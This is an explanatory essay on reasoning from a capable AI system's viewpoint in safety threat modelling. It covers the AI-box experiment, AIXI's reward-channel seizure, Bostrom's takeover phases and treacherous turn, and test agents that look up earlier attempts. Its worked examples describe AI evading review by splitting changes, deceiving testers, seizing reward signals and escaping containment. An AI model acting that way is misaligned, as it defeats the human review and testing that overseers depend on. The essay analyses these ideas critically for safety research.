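# Reasoning from a capable AI system's viewpoint in safety analysis and threat modelling

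## What does it mean to reason from an AI system's viewpoint?

Viewpoint reasoning is a way of analysing AI safety. The analyst starts from a system's goal, abilities and situation, supposes that a person, rule or safeguard could stop the system from reaching that goal, and asks what the system would do next. Many people use the method, but it has no settled name. It came from computer security, where engineers test a design by asking how an attacker would get round it. Writers on AI risk then used it to argue that very capable systems could do great harm without anyone intending it, and AI developers now use it when deciding which safeguards their models need.

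### One rule seen from two sides

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its cloud computing account and tells it to cut the monthly bill. The company also requires a person to approve any change worth more than $10,000 a month.

The engineer who wrote the rule sees it as a safeguard. Large changes can break things, so someone reviews each one first, and small changes aren't worth reviewing. The engineer tries a $15,000 change, sees the request for approval arrive, and concludes that the rule works.

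The analyst starts from the agent's task. Suppose the agent could save $60,000 a month by shutting down the standby servers that take over when the main ones fail. If it proposes this as one change, the plan goes to a reviewer, who may refuse. If it makes twelve changes of $5,000 each, nobody reviews the plan. Let *S* be the saving and *p* the chance that the reviewer approves. Asking saves *pS* on average and splitting saves *S*, so the agent gains (1 − *p*)*S* by splitting. If *p* is 0.7, that is $18,000 a month. The engineer's test could not have revealed this incentive to avoid review, which is strongest for the plans the reviewer is most likely to reject, because the gain grows as approval becomes less likely.

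None of this requires the agent to dislike the reviewer. Engineers often recommend small changes because they are easier to undo, so an agent might split the plan out of good habit and end up in the same place. Nor does the calculation show that any real agent would do it: an agent whose training had taught it to care what the rule is for would bring the whole plan to the reviewer. The analyst has found a gap and a reason to go through it, and the obvious repair is to add up a month's changes before comparing them with the limit. (Human-centred analysis, which starts from what people and organisations do or fail to do, might find a different gap, such as a reviewer with two hundred requests a day.)

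### The basic terms

In this kind of analysis, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on independence, defining an AI agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For the agent in the example, the lower bill is the final goal and getting twelve changes through without review is an instrumental one.

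Misalignment means that a system has goals or dispositions its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines it more narrowly as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include any case where a researcher could in principle find the reason for the harm in the system or its training, even if the model cannot put that reason into words.

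The computing agent shows where they draw the lines. If it shuts down the standby servers because nobody told it that a hospital depends on them, that is a mistake. If an employee instructs it to bring the company down, that is misuse. If it splits the plan because the reviewer would refuse, that is misalignment, and this is the case for which viewpoint reasoning is mainly useful. (They set apart structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault.)

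A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with what abilities and against what safeguards. For the largest AI risks, Rohin Shah asks for a threat model with two parts: a development model of how people come to build general AI, and a risk model of how that leads to catastrophe. The discussion site LessWrong includes both parts in its definition.

Shah and colleagues give a small example that combines a development model with viewpoint reasoning. Developers train a system to write code and reward it according to how many of its changes are deployed. The system learns the goal of getting changes deployed, which is close to writing good code but not the same, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Its record looks good, so the developers give it more permissions and less supervision. This gives it more ways to get changes deployed,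 and by then evading oversight has become an instrumental goal. The account of the training is the development model. Most of the rest comes from viewpoint reasoning, which here means asking at each step what such a system would find useful next.

### What computer security contributed

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Security Mindset* that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, while security means thinking about how someone could make them fail. *Wired* ran the essay in March 2008 under its earlier title, *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*. Schneier describes first hearing about SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint the liquid on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The designer had assumed that the mark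 shows who owns an object, but it shows only whose liquid is on it.

Schneier also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but someone with a security mindset wonders who else knows the name. One question Schneier recommends asking applies directly to the computing bill: "Could I follow the letter of this law but get around the spirit?"

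The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the link to AI in "Perspective-taking and tenacity", a section of his Arbital page *AI safety mindset*. His example is a programmer who invents a cipher that uses XOR to combine a message with a secret key, repeated to cover the whole message. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It is very fast, and the output looks like noise.

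It is also easy to break. If the key is *k* bytes long, then any two message bytes that stand *k* places apart meet the same key byte. Combining the two encrypted bytes cancels the key:

*c*ᵢ ⊕ *c*ᵢ₊ₖ = *m*ᵢ ⊕ *m*ᵢ₊ₖ

Here *m* is the message, *c* is the encrypted text and ⊕ is XOR. What remains depends only on the message, and ordinary language is full of patterns. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that the programmer misses this because he pictures an adversary who looks at a lot of random-seeming bits and gives up. The remedy is to keep searching as someone would who badly wants to read the message and will not stop. Yudkowsky applied the same rule to AI in the AI-box experiment, by asking what he would do if he were shut inside a secure server.

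Able people can fail in this way. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher at college in the early 1970s and believed no government could crack it. In *Beware of Snake Oil* (1991), he recalls finding the same scheme years later in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, objected to the advice to think like an attacker in *Think Like An Attacker?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008). Shostack argued that most people don't know how attackers spend their days or approach a problem, so the advice is about as helpful as telling them to think like a professional chef. Shostack preferred to start from something engineers do know, the design of their own software. The cryptographer John Kelsey replied below the post that the main point of the advice is to get designers to stop looking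 for reasons why attacks are impossible. As a consultant, Kelsey had often found serious holes just by asking a designer "why can't I do X" two or three times, because the designer usually had all the information already but had never looked.

Kelsey's version is the one that applies to AI. Anyone who knows the system can list the actions available to it and ask what each would achieve, even though no one has experienced being a language model.

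### A system that need not be an enemy

Unlike a burglar, who wants the lock to fail, an AI agent does not start out wanting its safeguards to fail, and if its developers have done their work well, it is on their side. Arbital therefore changes the question to whether some clever, unexpected action would give the system more of what it is aiming at than the intended one.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought that the goal of compressing its sensory data ever better would lead an AI to do science and make art. This is partly right, since a scientific law can describe many observations briefly. But the AI could achieve this goal far better by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, which would let it compress a large amount of apparent noise to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber was reluctant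 to look for an option that would satisfy the goal better than the ones he valued.

This also changes the remedy. Developers can contain an AI, much as a lock keeps out a burglar, but they also choose what the AI is trying to do. Arbital therefore makes an AI that does not want to cause harm the first line of defence and treats containment as a backup. In the computing example, such an agent would count a saving only if the reviewer had knowingly agreed to it. Shah and colleagues try to train a model with the right goals, but they also treat it as an "untrusted insider", a notion from computer security, and limit and monitor its access in case the training failed.

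Researchers disagree about how far the comparison with security extends. In the discussion below Arbital's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano separated two worries. The first is that developers may optimise a system for some target and dislike the result, as in the compression case. The second is that they may optimise for one target and get a system that pursues another. Christiano found it "pretty defensible" to assume that a maximiser will maximise well. He found it much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence, and thought the page had not argued for it. Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans care about other things, and that a capable system with the wrong target might pretend to have the right one.

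The answer shows that what the second worry describes can happen. But one case, from a process quite unlike the training of a language model, is weak evidence of how often it happens. The computing example needs only the first worry, because the agent wants a lower bill, as instructed, and that is enough to make splitting worthwhile.

### Beliefs and goals as a means of prediction

Talk of what an agent "wants" raises the question of whether a machine can want anything. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, offered a way to predict machines' behaviour without settling that question. He imagined playing chess against a computer. A player could try to predict its moves by tracing its electrical states (the physical stance), which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could also follow its program (the design stance), until the program grows too complex even for its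 designers to follow. The player can still assume that the machine is well designed for winning, and work out the best move given its goals, the rules and the information it has. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

Dennett pointed out that the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its stored information and goal specifications. Someone who takes the intentional stance is not claiming that the machine has experiences, and can drop the stance at will. The same person can use the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the design stance when redesigning it. A safety analyst does much the same, using the intentional stance to see that splitting would benefit the system and the design stance to write the monthly limit.

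The stance also restricts what the analyst may read into the system. It brings over rationality, perception and action, and leaves human tastes and moods behind. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against smuggling them back in, and borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would share the artist's idea of beauty. An artificial agent might care about nothing except counting grains of sand. So the analyst may suppose that the computing agent will look for savings, and has no business supposing that it resents being refused. (Models that learn from human writing may well reproduce human patterns of behaviour, but that is a matter for testing.)

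Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. The goals may not single out one best move, or the predictor may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. The machine may also have a flaw that makes it do something no rational player would. With current AI systems, uncertainty about the goal is probably the most serious of these problems. The rules of chess define a chess program's aim, but after training a language model, developers still have to find out what it aims at.

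Bostrom lists three ways to reason about a system whose final goal we don't know. We can trust that the designers installed the goal they meant to, infer the goal from a human's if the system is a copy of that human, or reason from instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal. The third requires the least knowledge of the particular system, but we also learn little about that system from it.

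### Four uses and the evidence they need

People use viewpoint reasoning to find possible failures, argue that a safeguard is insufficient, predict behaviour, and estimate probability. Each use requires more evidence than the one before.

To identify a possible failure, the analyst only needs to find an action that is available to the agent and would serve its goal. Far-fetched ideas are welcome at this stage, because ruling one out takes only an hour of checking the account settings. Arbital cites the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, who treat every crash as a security flaw, however unusual its cause.

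To argue that a safeguard is insufficient, the analyst must show that the route works, for example that the account accepts twelve related changes without raising an alarm. One success is enough, and Arbital explains why in terms of logic. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, whereas a security engineer needs a design *d* such that every attack *a* within the opponent's reach fails against *d*. One working attack disproves that claim, and no number of failed attacks proves it. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they test safeguards against human misuse. If their own testers get through, the safeguards need strengthening. An outsider might try harder than testers who fail, so they give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. After proving that a hole exists, the analyst still has to decide what to fix first, because, as Christiano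 noted in the same discussion, the choice is often between failing for one reason and failing for another.

Predicting behaviour requires knowledge of the particular agent, including what its training taught it to aim at, whether it notices that it can split its changes, and whether it gives any weight to the reviewer's role. All of Dennett's difficulties apply here, and the best evidence is a record of what the agent does in similar situations. That record can differ from the verdict on the safeguard. If an agent never splits its changes, that is reassuring about that agent, but the rule will still have a gap when the company installs next year's model.

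To estimate how likely the computing agent is to cause an outage, one would have to know how often training produces an agent that cares about the bill and not about the rule, how often a plan comes up that a reviewer would refuse, how often the agent then splits the plan, and how often nobody notices before the main servers fail. Imagining the agent's position helps a little in estimating how often it would split the plan, and hardly at all with the other rates. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so describing a plausible route to harm does not by itself estimate the risk. Developers do not always estimate the risk of the scenarios they describe. Shah and colleagues say that they prepare for dangers "even before they start to appear likely", provided they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise. A reader who finds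 a scenario in their threat models can infer that they thought it worth guarding against, but needs other evidence to judge how likely it is.

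## What did the early AI safety arguments infer this way?

Between 2001 and 2014 a few writers, mainly Yudkowsky and Bostrom, used viewpoint reasoning to argue that a very capable AI could escape its makers' control. They usually asked the reader to imagine a case and then drew a conclusion from it. Some of these conclusions follow from the case alone, but others need a further premise about the AI's motives, speed or opportunities.

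### An AI that doesn't hit back

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) started with the easiest mistake to make in viewpoint reasoning, which is to put yourself in the machine's place and assume it shares your instincts. Its example is someone punching an AI in the nose. A person would hit back, or would need some self-restraint not to. A very young AI might only note that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. An older one might work out that the punch was deliberate, and could then try to prevent the next collision, the attacker's next decision to punch, or the motive behind that decision. Hitting the attacker isn't an obvious way to do any of these.

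To reinvent retaliation, an AI would have to realise that somebody meant to harm it in particular, that two parties can be opponents, as in chess, and that people are less likely to punch someone they expect to hit back. It would then have to decide that hitting back was worth the reaction of onlookers who saw a machine hit a human. Humans don't need to reason through any of this, because they evolved to retaliate by reflex. Yudkowsky concluded that selfishness, resentment and the urge to overthrow the chief are evolved traits, and that nobody should expect them to appear in source code by accident.

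This works well against anyone who thinks an AI will rebel because they would, but it doesn't show that an AI won't resist. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 GB of memory to predict congestion. Someone who hates the machine pulls out 1 GB. Yudkowsky uses the case to show how hard it would be for the AI to form the idea that anyone hates it. But the AI already has a reason to want the memory back that doesn't depend on pride or fear, because it predicts traffic worse without it. Later writers built on reasons of this kind under the name "instrumental convergence", the thesis that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful.

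The argument also depends on how people build AI. Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a mind more or less deliberately, so that it would lack any human trait they didn't put there. Developers now train language models on human writing, which contains many examples of people retaliating. Yudkowsky foresaw that an AI would have read the internet and met thousands or millions of hints that humans retaliate, but he treated these as facts it would know about people, not as a source of its own habits. His argument removes one reason to expect current systems to retaliate, but they may still learn to do so from their training data.

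Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge makes much of the later literature easier to understand. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should cautiously assume ten times that, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious in the engineer's way, and so to plan for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, has its own advanced nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts from its programmers. An engineer can design for heavy trucks without predicting that they will come. But Yudkowsky also thought very rapid self-improvement was the most likely course of events, so he used the same scenario as both a design requirement and a forecast, and a forecast needs much more evidence.

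Yudkowsky also opposed treating the AI as a prisoner. He argued that layers of safeguards mostly address what happens after the AI has begun to go wrong, when the designers have already failed. He was impatient with stories in which an AI, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture about prime numbers), turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. Such stories are frightening because everyone in the audience can tell that the person didn't mean this. If people can tell, he reasoned, perhaps designers can build an AI that can tell too. But an AI could know what someone meant without caring about it, and he considered building an AI that *wants* to learn what is good to be the part of the problem unique to his field.

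### The AI-box experiment

Other people proposed running the AI on a sealed computer and letting it exchange text with one trusted person, hoping that this would make its goals matter less. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently capable AI would persuade that person to let it out. People usually replied that nothing typed could overcome a firm decision to say no, and in 2002 Yudkowsky proposed testing this with a game.

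One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They talk by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper must pay attention throughout but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. The AI player can argue however he likes, honestly or not, but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world. He wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Afterwards both players keep everything secret except the result.

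Playing the AI, Yudkowsky won in March 2002 with $10 at stake and again in July with $20 at stake. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He disclosed almost nothing about his method, except that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

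Three wins in five games are weak evidence of how often this would work. If the games were independent, with the same chance of success each time, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 15% to 95%. The games weren't a random sample either. The first two gatekeepers said they couldn't imagine any argument that would move them, while the last three seemed to Yudkowsky more curious than convinced of this. He called the results anecdotal evidence.

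A single win would refute the claim that no one could persuade a determined gatekeeper, provided the gatekeeper really was determined. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read one and say "I would have done it differently", but the secrecy also prevents readers from telling whether an argument would work on a real guard or only in a game. For example, a gatekeeper might have given in to help make people take AI risk seriously. The rules excluded such real-world inducements, and Yudkowsky says he kept to their spirit, but only the players know what they typed. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* records a later game between other people, so the result doesn't depend on Yudkowsky alone, though secrecy was normal in those games too.

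It is also hard to know whether escape is easier in the game than it would be in reality. A gatekeeper who lets out a pretend AI loses a few dollars and some pride, so the decision is far easier than letting out a real one. But the AI player is only human and has one evening, while a real AI might have months, or several guards to choose from.

The games do support Yudkowsky's more modest point that people's failure to think of an argument that would convince them is poor evidence that none exists. Some gatekeepers confidently predicted their own behaviour and were wrong. The games provide no evidence about whether an AI would want to leave the box, because the rules gave the AI player that aim.

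### AIXI and the reward button

AIXI's motive is part of its definition, so nobody has to guess it. AIXI is the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every computable account of its surroundings, gives simpler accounts more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The reward is a number the agent receives through an input channel. Hutter imagined that people would control this channel and train the agent by rewarding what they liked.

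Arbital credits Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, with noticing that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the reward channel than by doing what the people giving the rewards want. To see this, the reader has to imagine both plans from the agent's side and compare the total rewards.

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 at each step, and that honest work earns a 1 on 80% of steps. Trying to seize the reward channel takes 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. The attempt has an 85% chance of success. If it succeeds, the agent gets a 1 on every remaining step. If it fails, its makers switch it off and it gets nothing more.

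| Expected total reward | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 800 | 8,000 |
| Seize the channel | 0.85 × 900 = 765 | 0.85 × 9,900 = 8,415 |

An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead does the work, and one that looks 10,000 steps ahead takes the channel. In general, if work earns *r* per step, seizing the channel takes *c* steps, and the agent looks *T* steps ahead, then seizing pays when the chance of success *q* satisfies

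*q* > *rT* / (*T* − *c*)

As *T* grows, the right-hand side falls towards *r*. A very far-sighted agent that earns 80% of the possible reward will therefore try any plan with a more than 80% chance of success. The makers could delay this by raising *r* to 0.9, because work would then earn 9,000 over the longer period, more than the 8,415 from seizing the channel. But the agent would still seize the channel once it found a plan more than about 91% likely to work.

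So seizing the signal isn't always the better plan. It is in Arbital's version, which assumes an agent powerful enough to make its control complete and permanent, meaning that *q* is close to 1 and *T* is enormous. In 2001 Yudkowsky had described a similar "wirehead" failure, in which an AI comes to value an internal indicator instead of the thing it was meant to indicate, but he classed it as a malfunction. AIXI doesn't malfunction when it takes the channel, because it is defined only to maximise the signal. The example is useful, according to Arbital, because that definition is an equation, so its proponents can't respond to a predicted disaster by saying they meant something else, as they could with a loosely worded proposal.

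The inference is weaker for real systems. No one can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computation. Developers do train language models with rewards, but a system need not aim at the reward that shaped it, just as people shaped by natural selection don't aim to have as many descendants as possible. Researchers need experiments to find out whether training produces reward seeking (acting to get a high score from whatever does the grading).

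### Humanity as the mind in the box

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity inside the box, in the AI's place. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, and each change carries one bit. The flickering stops after about seven weeks. The full message is 4,194,304 bits long and forms a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell.

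The best minds on Earth spend ten years on the first grid. Two theories survive, one of which treats the grid as a picture of objects in a world with five spatial dimensions. The first 128 bits of a second grid are enough to decide between them. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. Over the following millennia, people realise that they live in a computer simulation, and that the beings who run it are waving their tentacles to teach them the word for "rock".

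Humanity decides to act stupid. It studies its alien keepers' psychology, gets them to connect it to their internet, and eventually gains the means to act in their world. From the start of the conversation, this takes half a billion years for humanity but three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

Those two figures imply that the humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. At that rate, the ten years between grids are five thousandths of a second to the aliens, who are sending a video at about 190 frames a second. Clever people could get so much out of so little because they have ten years to study each frame.

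The story is a good corrective to the picture of a boxed AI that sits and waits for the next question. If a system is much faster than its keepers, it can do a great deal of planning during a pause they barely notice. But the story's conclusion depends heavily on its premises. The speed ratio is arbitrary, and humanity has to keep one secret plan going for half a billion years without anyone spoiling it. The humans also have human motives. They fear that the aliens might switch them off, and they look down on beings so slow and dim. Readers sympathise with the escape because they would want to escape too, which is the habit of mind that Yudkowsky had warned against seven years earlier. The story can support a claim about what a fast and clever mind could do, but not about what an AI would want.

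### What a falling apple reveals

Yudkowsky also concluded that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. In his view, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a serious candidate by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky states a limit on how much anyone can learn from data, which is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty well-chosen bits can therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and four million bits could do far more. His point was that people who hear the word "limit" assume it lies near what they are used to.

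In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with a long investigation on LessWrong, agreeing that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. From two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly, it might work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions. A third would show that motion can speed up or slow down. After that, new frames soon add very little, and frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that wasn't in the first 2,000.

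The harder problem is that the video doesn't contain the right evidence. Newton's theory is that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, the gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one a little over a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a mistake in dividing by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of that attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. titotal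 argues that no one performs that experiment by accident.

Many other theories fit the video just as well. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by gravity, the viewer has to assume an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. titotal's two sample images illustrate the point, because both were made with computer graphics software that contained no theory of gravity.

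More frames wouldn't help. A common way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose general relativity plus an unseen planet takes 100 more bits than "things accelerate downwards at a steady rate". The simpler account is then 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times more probable at the start. If both predict every frame equally well to within the camera's precision, that ratio is unchanged after two thousand frames.

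There are fair replies to this objection. Yudkowsky said only that the theory would be under consideration, whereas titotal took him to mean that it would seem fairly likely. Simplicity also depends on which mathematics one is used to, and Einstein's equations might look about as short as Newton's to a mind familiar with curved spaces. The accelerating spaceship is also less of a rival than it appears, since Einstein started from the similarity between gravity and acceleration when he developed general relativity. But none of these replies provides a measurement that would distinguish the theories. It seems plausible that a superintelligence would list general relativity as a possibility after three frames, but it would need observations that the webcam can't provide to have good reason to believe the theory or base a plan on it.

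titotal didn't think this was very reassuring, because no real AI would start with three frames and no other knowledge. A language model has read the physics textbooks. In practice the thin channel may not stay thin, either. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tested how well AI agents could discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs some agents could see old logs or shared folders, and they sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. A designer who wants to know what a boxed system could learn should probably spend less time on the limits of inference and more on checking what else is in the box.

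### Ability and motive

Yudkowsky (2008) combined several of these ideas in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

They do so partly because they consult their own minds. This is a sensible way to predict other people, who have much the same brain, but it goes wrong with anything else that produces designs or plans. The theologian William Paley inferred a designer with purposes from the intricate parts of living things, and Darwin later found a process that produces such parts without having a viewpoint. Film-makers also model software on human minds. In *The Matrix*, an artificial agent loses its composure while questioning a prisoner, and its face takes on the human expression of disgust.

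Yudkowsky also named an error that is easy to make in the other direction, the giant cheesecake fallacy, which is to infer that an AI will do something because it could. His example is that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them a mile high. Nobody believes this, because there is no stated reason why a superintelligence would want to. The missing motive is much harder to notice when the conclusion is that AI will cure all diseases or kill everyone, but those conclusions also require a motive as well as an ability. Checking for a motive is a useful test of any reasoning from an AI's viewpoint, including Yudkowsky's, and *That Alien Message* fails it unless the reader supplies the motive.

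The chapter assumes a smaller speedup than the story does. Signals in the brain travel at perhaps a millionth of the speed that physics allows, so Yudkowsky considered a mind like ours running a million times faster. It would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds. If its overseers took a day to discuss a worrying result, it would have some 2,700 years to prepare for their decision. At this speed, the three days of the alien story would give the boxed mind about 8,200 years instead of half a billion, but that would still be enough for most purposes.

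So overseers shouldn't count on noticing a problem and responding in time. This doesn't necessarily mean that the AI could carry out a year's worth of actions in 31 seconds. Thinking faster doesn't speed up chemical reactions, deliveries or experiments, and titotal's objection applies to all of them. Yudkowsky expected an AI that thinks quickly but acts slowly to look first for faster ways to act. That goal makes sense, but how long it would take to achieve depends on engineering and the physical world, and we can't learn much about that by reasoning from the AI's viewpoint.

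### Bostrom's takeover scenario

The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI project in four phases. At first the researchers do most of the work and the AI depends on them. Then the AI becomes better than they are at improving AI, and its abilities grow very quickly. Next it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative. Finally it acts openly, because nobody is strong enough to stop it.

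The story rests on three claims. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so it doesn't guarantee kindness. And a wide range of final goals would give the AI reason to acquire resources, including the ones people live on. It follows that the first superintelligence *could* have both the power and a reason to do things that wipe out humanity. Bostrom worded the premises with "may", "could" and "would likely", and they support taking the danger seriously but don't establish how probable it is.

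Bostrom needs only some route by which an AI with the wrong goals gets far enough ahead, so the details of the story matter less than they seem to. If each of the four phases had an 80% chance of following from the one before, this exact sequence would happen only about 41% of the time, but other routes could lead to the same outcome.

The weakest point for viewpoint reasoning is the second phase, since an AI can't grow quickly just because it would be useful to. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review, thought that Bostrom hadn't settled the matter. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress:

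d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and *R* is the difficulty. Once the AI does most of the work, *O* rises with *I*, so let *O* = *cI*. For the same AI with the same motive to improve, growth then depends on how *R* changes. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the increases in *O* and *R* cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If *R* rises with the square of *I*, growth slows down, even though the AI puts more and more effort into improving itself.

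The doubts that Brundage collected are mostly about these two quantities. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that difficulty might rise so steeply that AI progress would stall. Katja Grace, a researcher who led a reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology makes it advance faster. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which many people improve in many places, so one project could hardly outrun the rest of the world. They wrote in 2014 and 2015, before AI systems contributed much to AI research, and their objections are best read as questions about how large the two quantities would turn out to be. Hanson's objection differs because it also depends on other people's progress, which can't be determined from the AI's own situation.

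### The treacherous turn

Bostrom considered safety testing from the AI's side and argued that an AI could pass a test in a safe setting and still take over after release. If it has a goal its makers would reject, and understands that they will release it only if it behaves well, it has a good reason to behave well. A friendly AI would behave well too, so the makers can't tell the two apart from the test. The unfriendly AI would change its behaviour later, once it was strong enough for human opposition not to matter. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn.

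This is a convincing argument that passing a test doesn't *prove* an AI safe. But if we should expect good behaviour from both safe and dangerous AIs, then no amount of it can count in an AI's favour. One could even suspect that a dangerous AI already exists and is biding its time. Someone who accepts the argument without qualification has given up the main kind of evidence that could show them to be wrong.

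Passing a test is evidence that an AI is safe only if safe AIs are more likely to pass than dangerous ones. The objection would therefore hold if dangerous AIs were certain to pass every test, but most would presumably fail sometimes. Suppose that before testing we think an AI is 90% likely to be safe, 8% likely to be dangerous and careless, and 2% likely to be dangerous and perfectly careful. Suppose also that the careless kind has a 1% chance of failing each test, independently of the others.

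A careless AI would have had only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. Passing them lowers the probability that the AI is dangerous from 10% to about 2.6%, so good behaviour is considerable evidence of safety. Further tests help less and less, and the probability never drops below about 2.2%, because the tests can't distinguish a perfectly careful AI from a safe one. How worrying this is depends on the 2% probability we initially gave to the perfectly careful AI. The treacherous turn argument shows that such an AI is possible, but doesn't help us estimate how likely training is to produce one.

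To deceive its testers reliably, an AI needs a goal worth hiding, and it must realise it is being tested and know what the testers want to see. If these develop gradually, there should be a period when AIs try to hide things and do it badly, and developers who looked carefully would catch some of them. Developers may get no such warning if they all develop together.

Bostrom also described a turn that involves no deception. An AI may behave well because that is the best way it knows to reach its goal, and then discover a better way. The cloud computing agent could spend a year sending every large change to the reviewer before it noticed that it could split one up. It would have been honest throughout that year, and a search for hidden intentions would find nothing because there were none yet. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. The company would have to put the agent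 in a situation where splitting was easy to notice and worth a lot of money, and see what it did.

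## How can people reason about a system more capable than they are?

The cloud computing company knew which trick to test for, but a more capable agent might find one that nobody there had thought of. This is a problem for viewpoint reasoning, because an analyst who imagines being in the agent's position still has only their own ideas to draw on.

Chess shows why it is hard to predict exactly what a more capable system will do. Arbital's *Deep Blue* discusses the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Anyone who could have predicted all its moves could have beaten him too, by playing those moves. Its programmers couldn't play at that level, so they can't have known its moves in advance. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the same obstacle when he tried to write about greatly increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying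 "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. They would also learn the move only by running the program. The developers of an AI system similarly can either run it to see what it does or approve it without knowing exactly what it will do.

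### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this situation, in which an observer can predict something about the outcome of a more capable agent's actions without being able to predict the exact actions.

Suppose an amateur plays chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, gives every legal move a probability. An imaginary second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The amateur expects the same thing from both programs on any single turn, but very different things over a whole game. If a tenth of the amateur's probability each turn goes to moves that are in fact serious blunders, RandomBlue has only a 1.5% chance of getting through forty moves without playing one, while Deep Blue will hardly ever play one.

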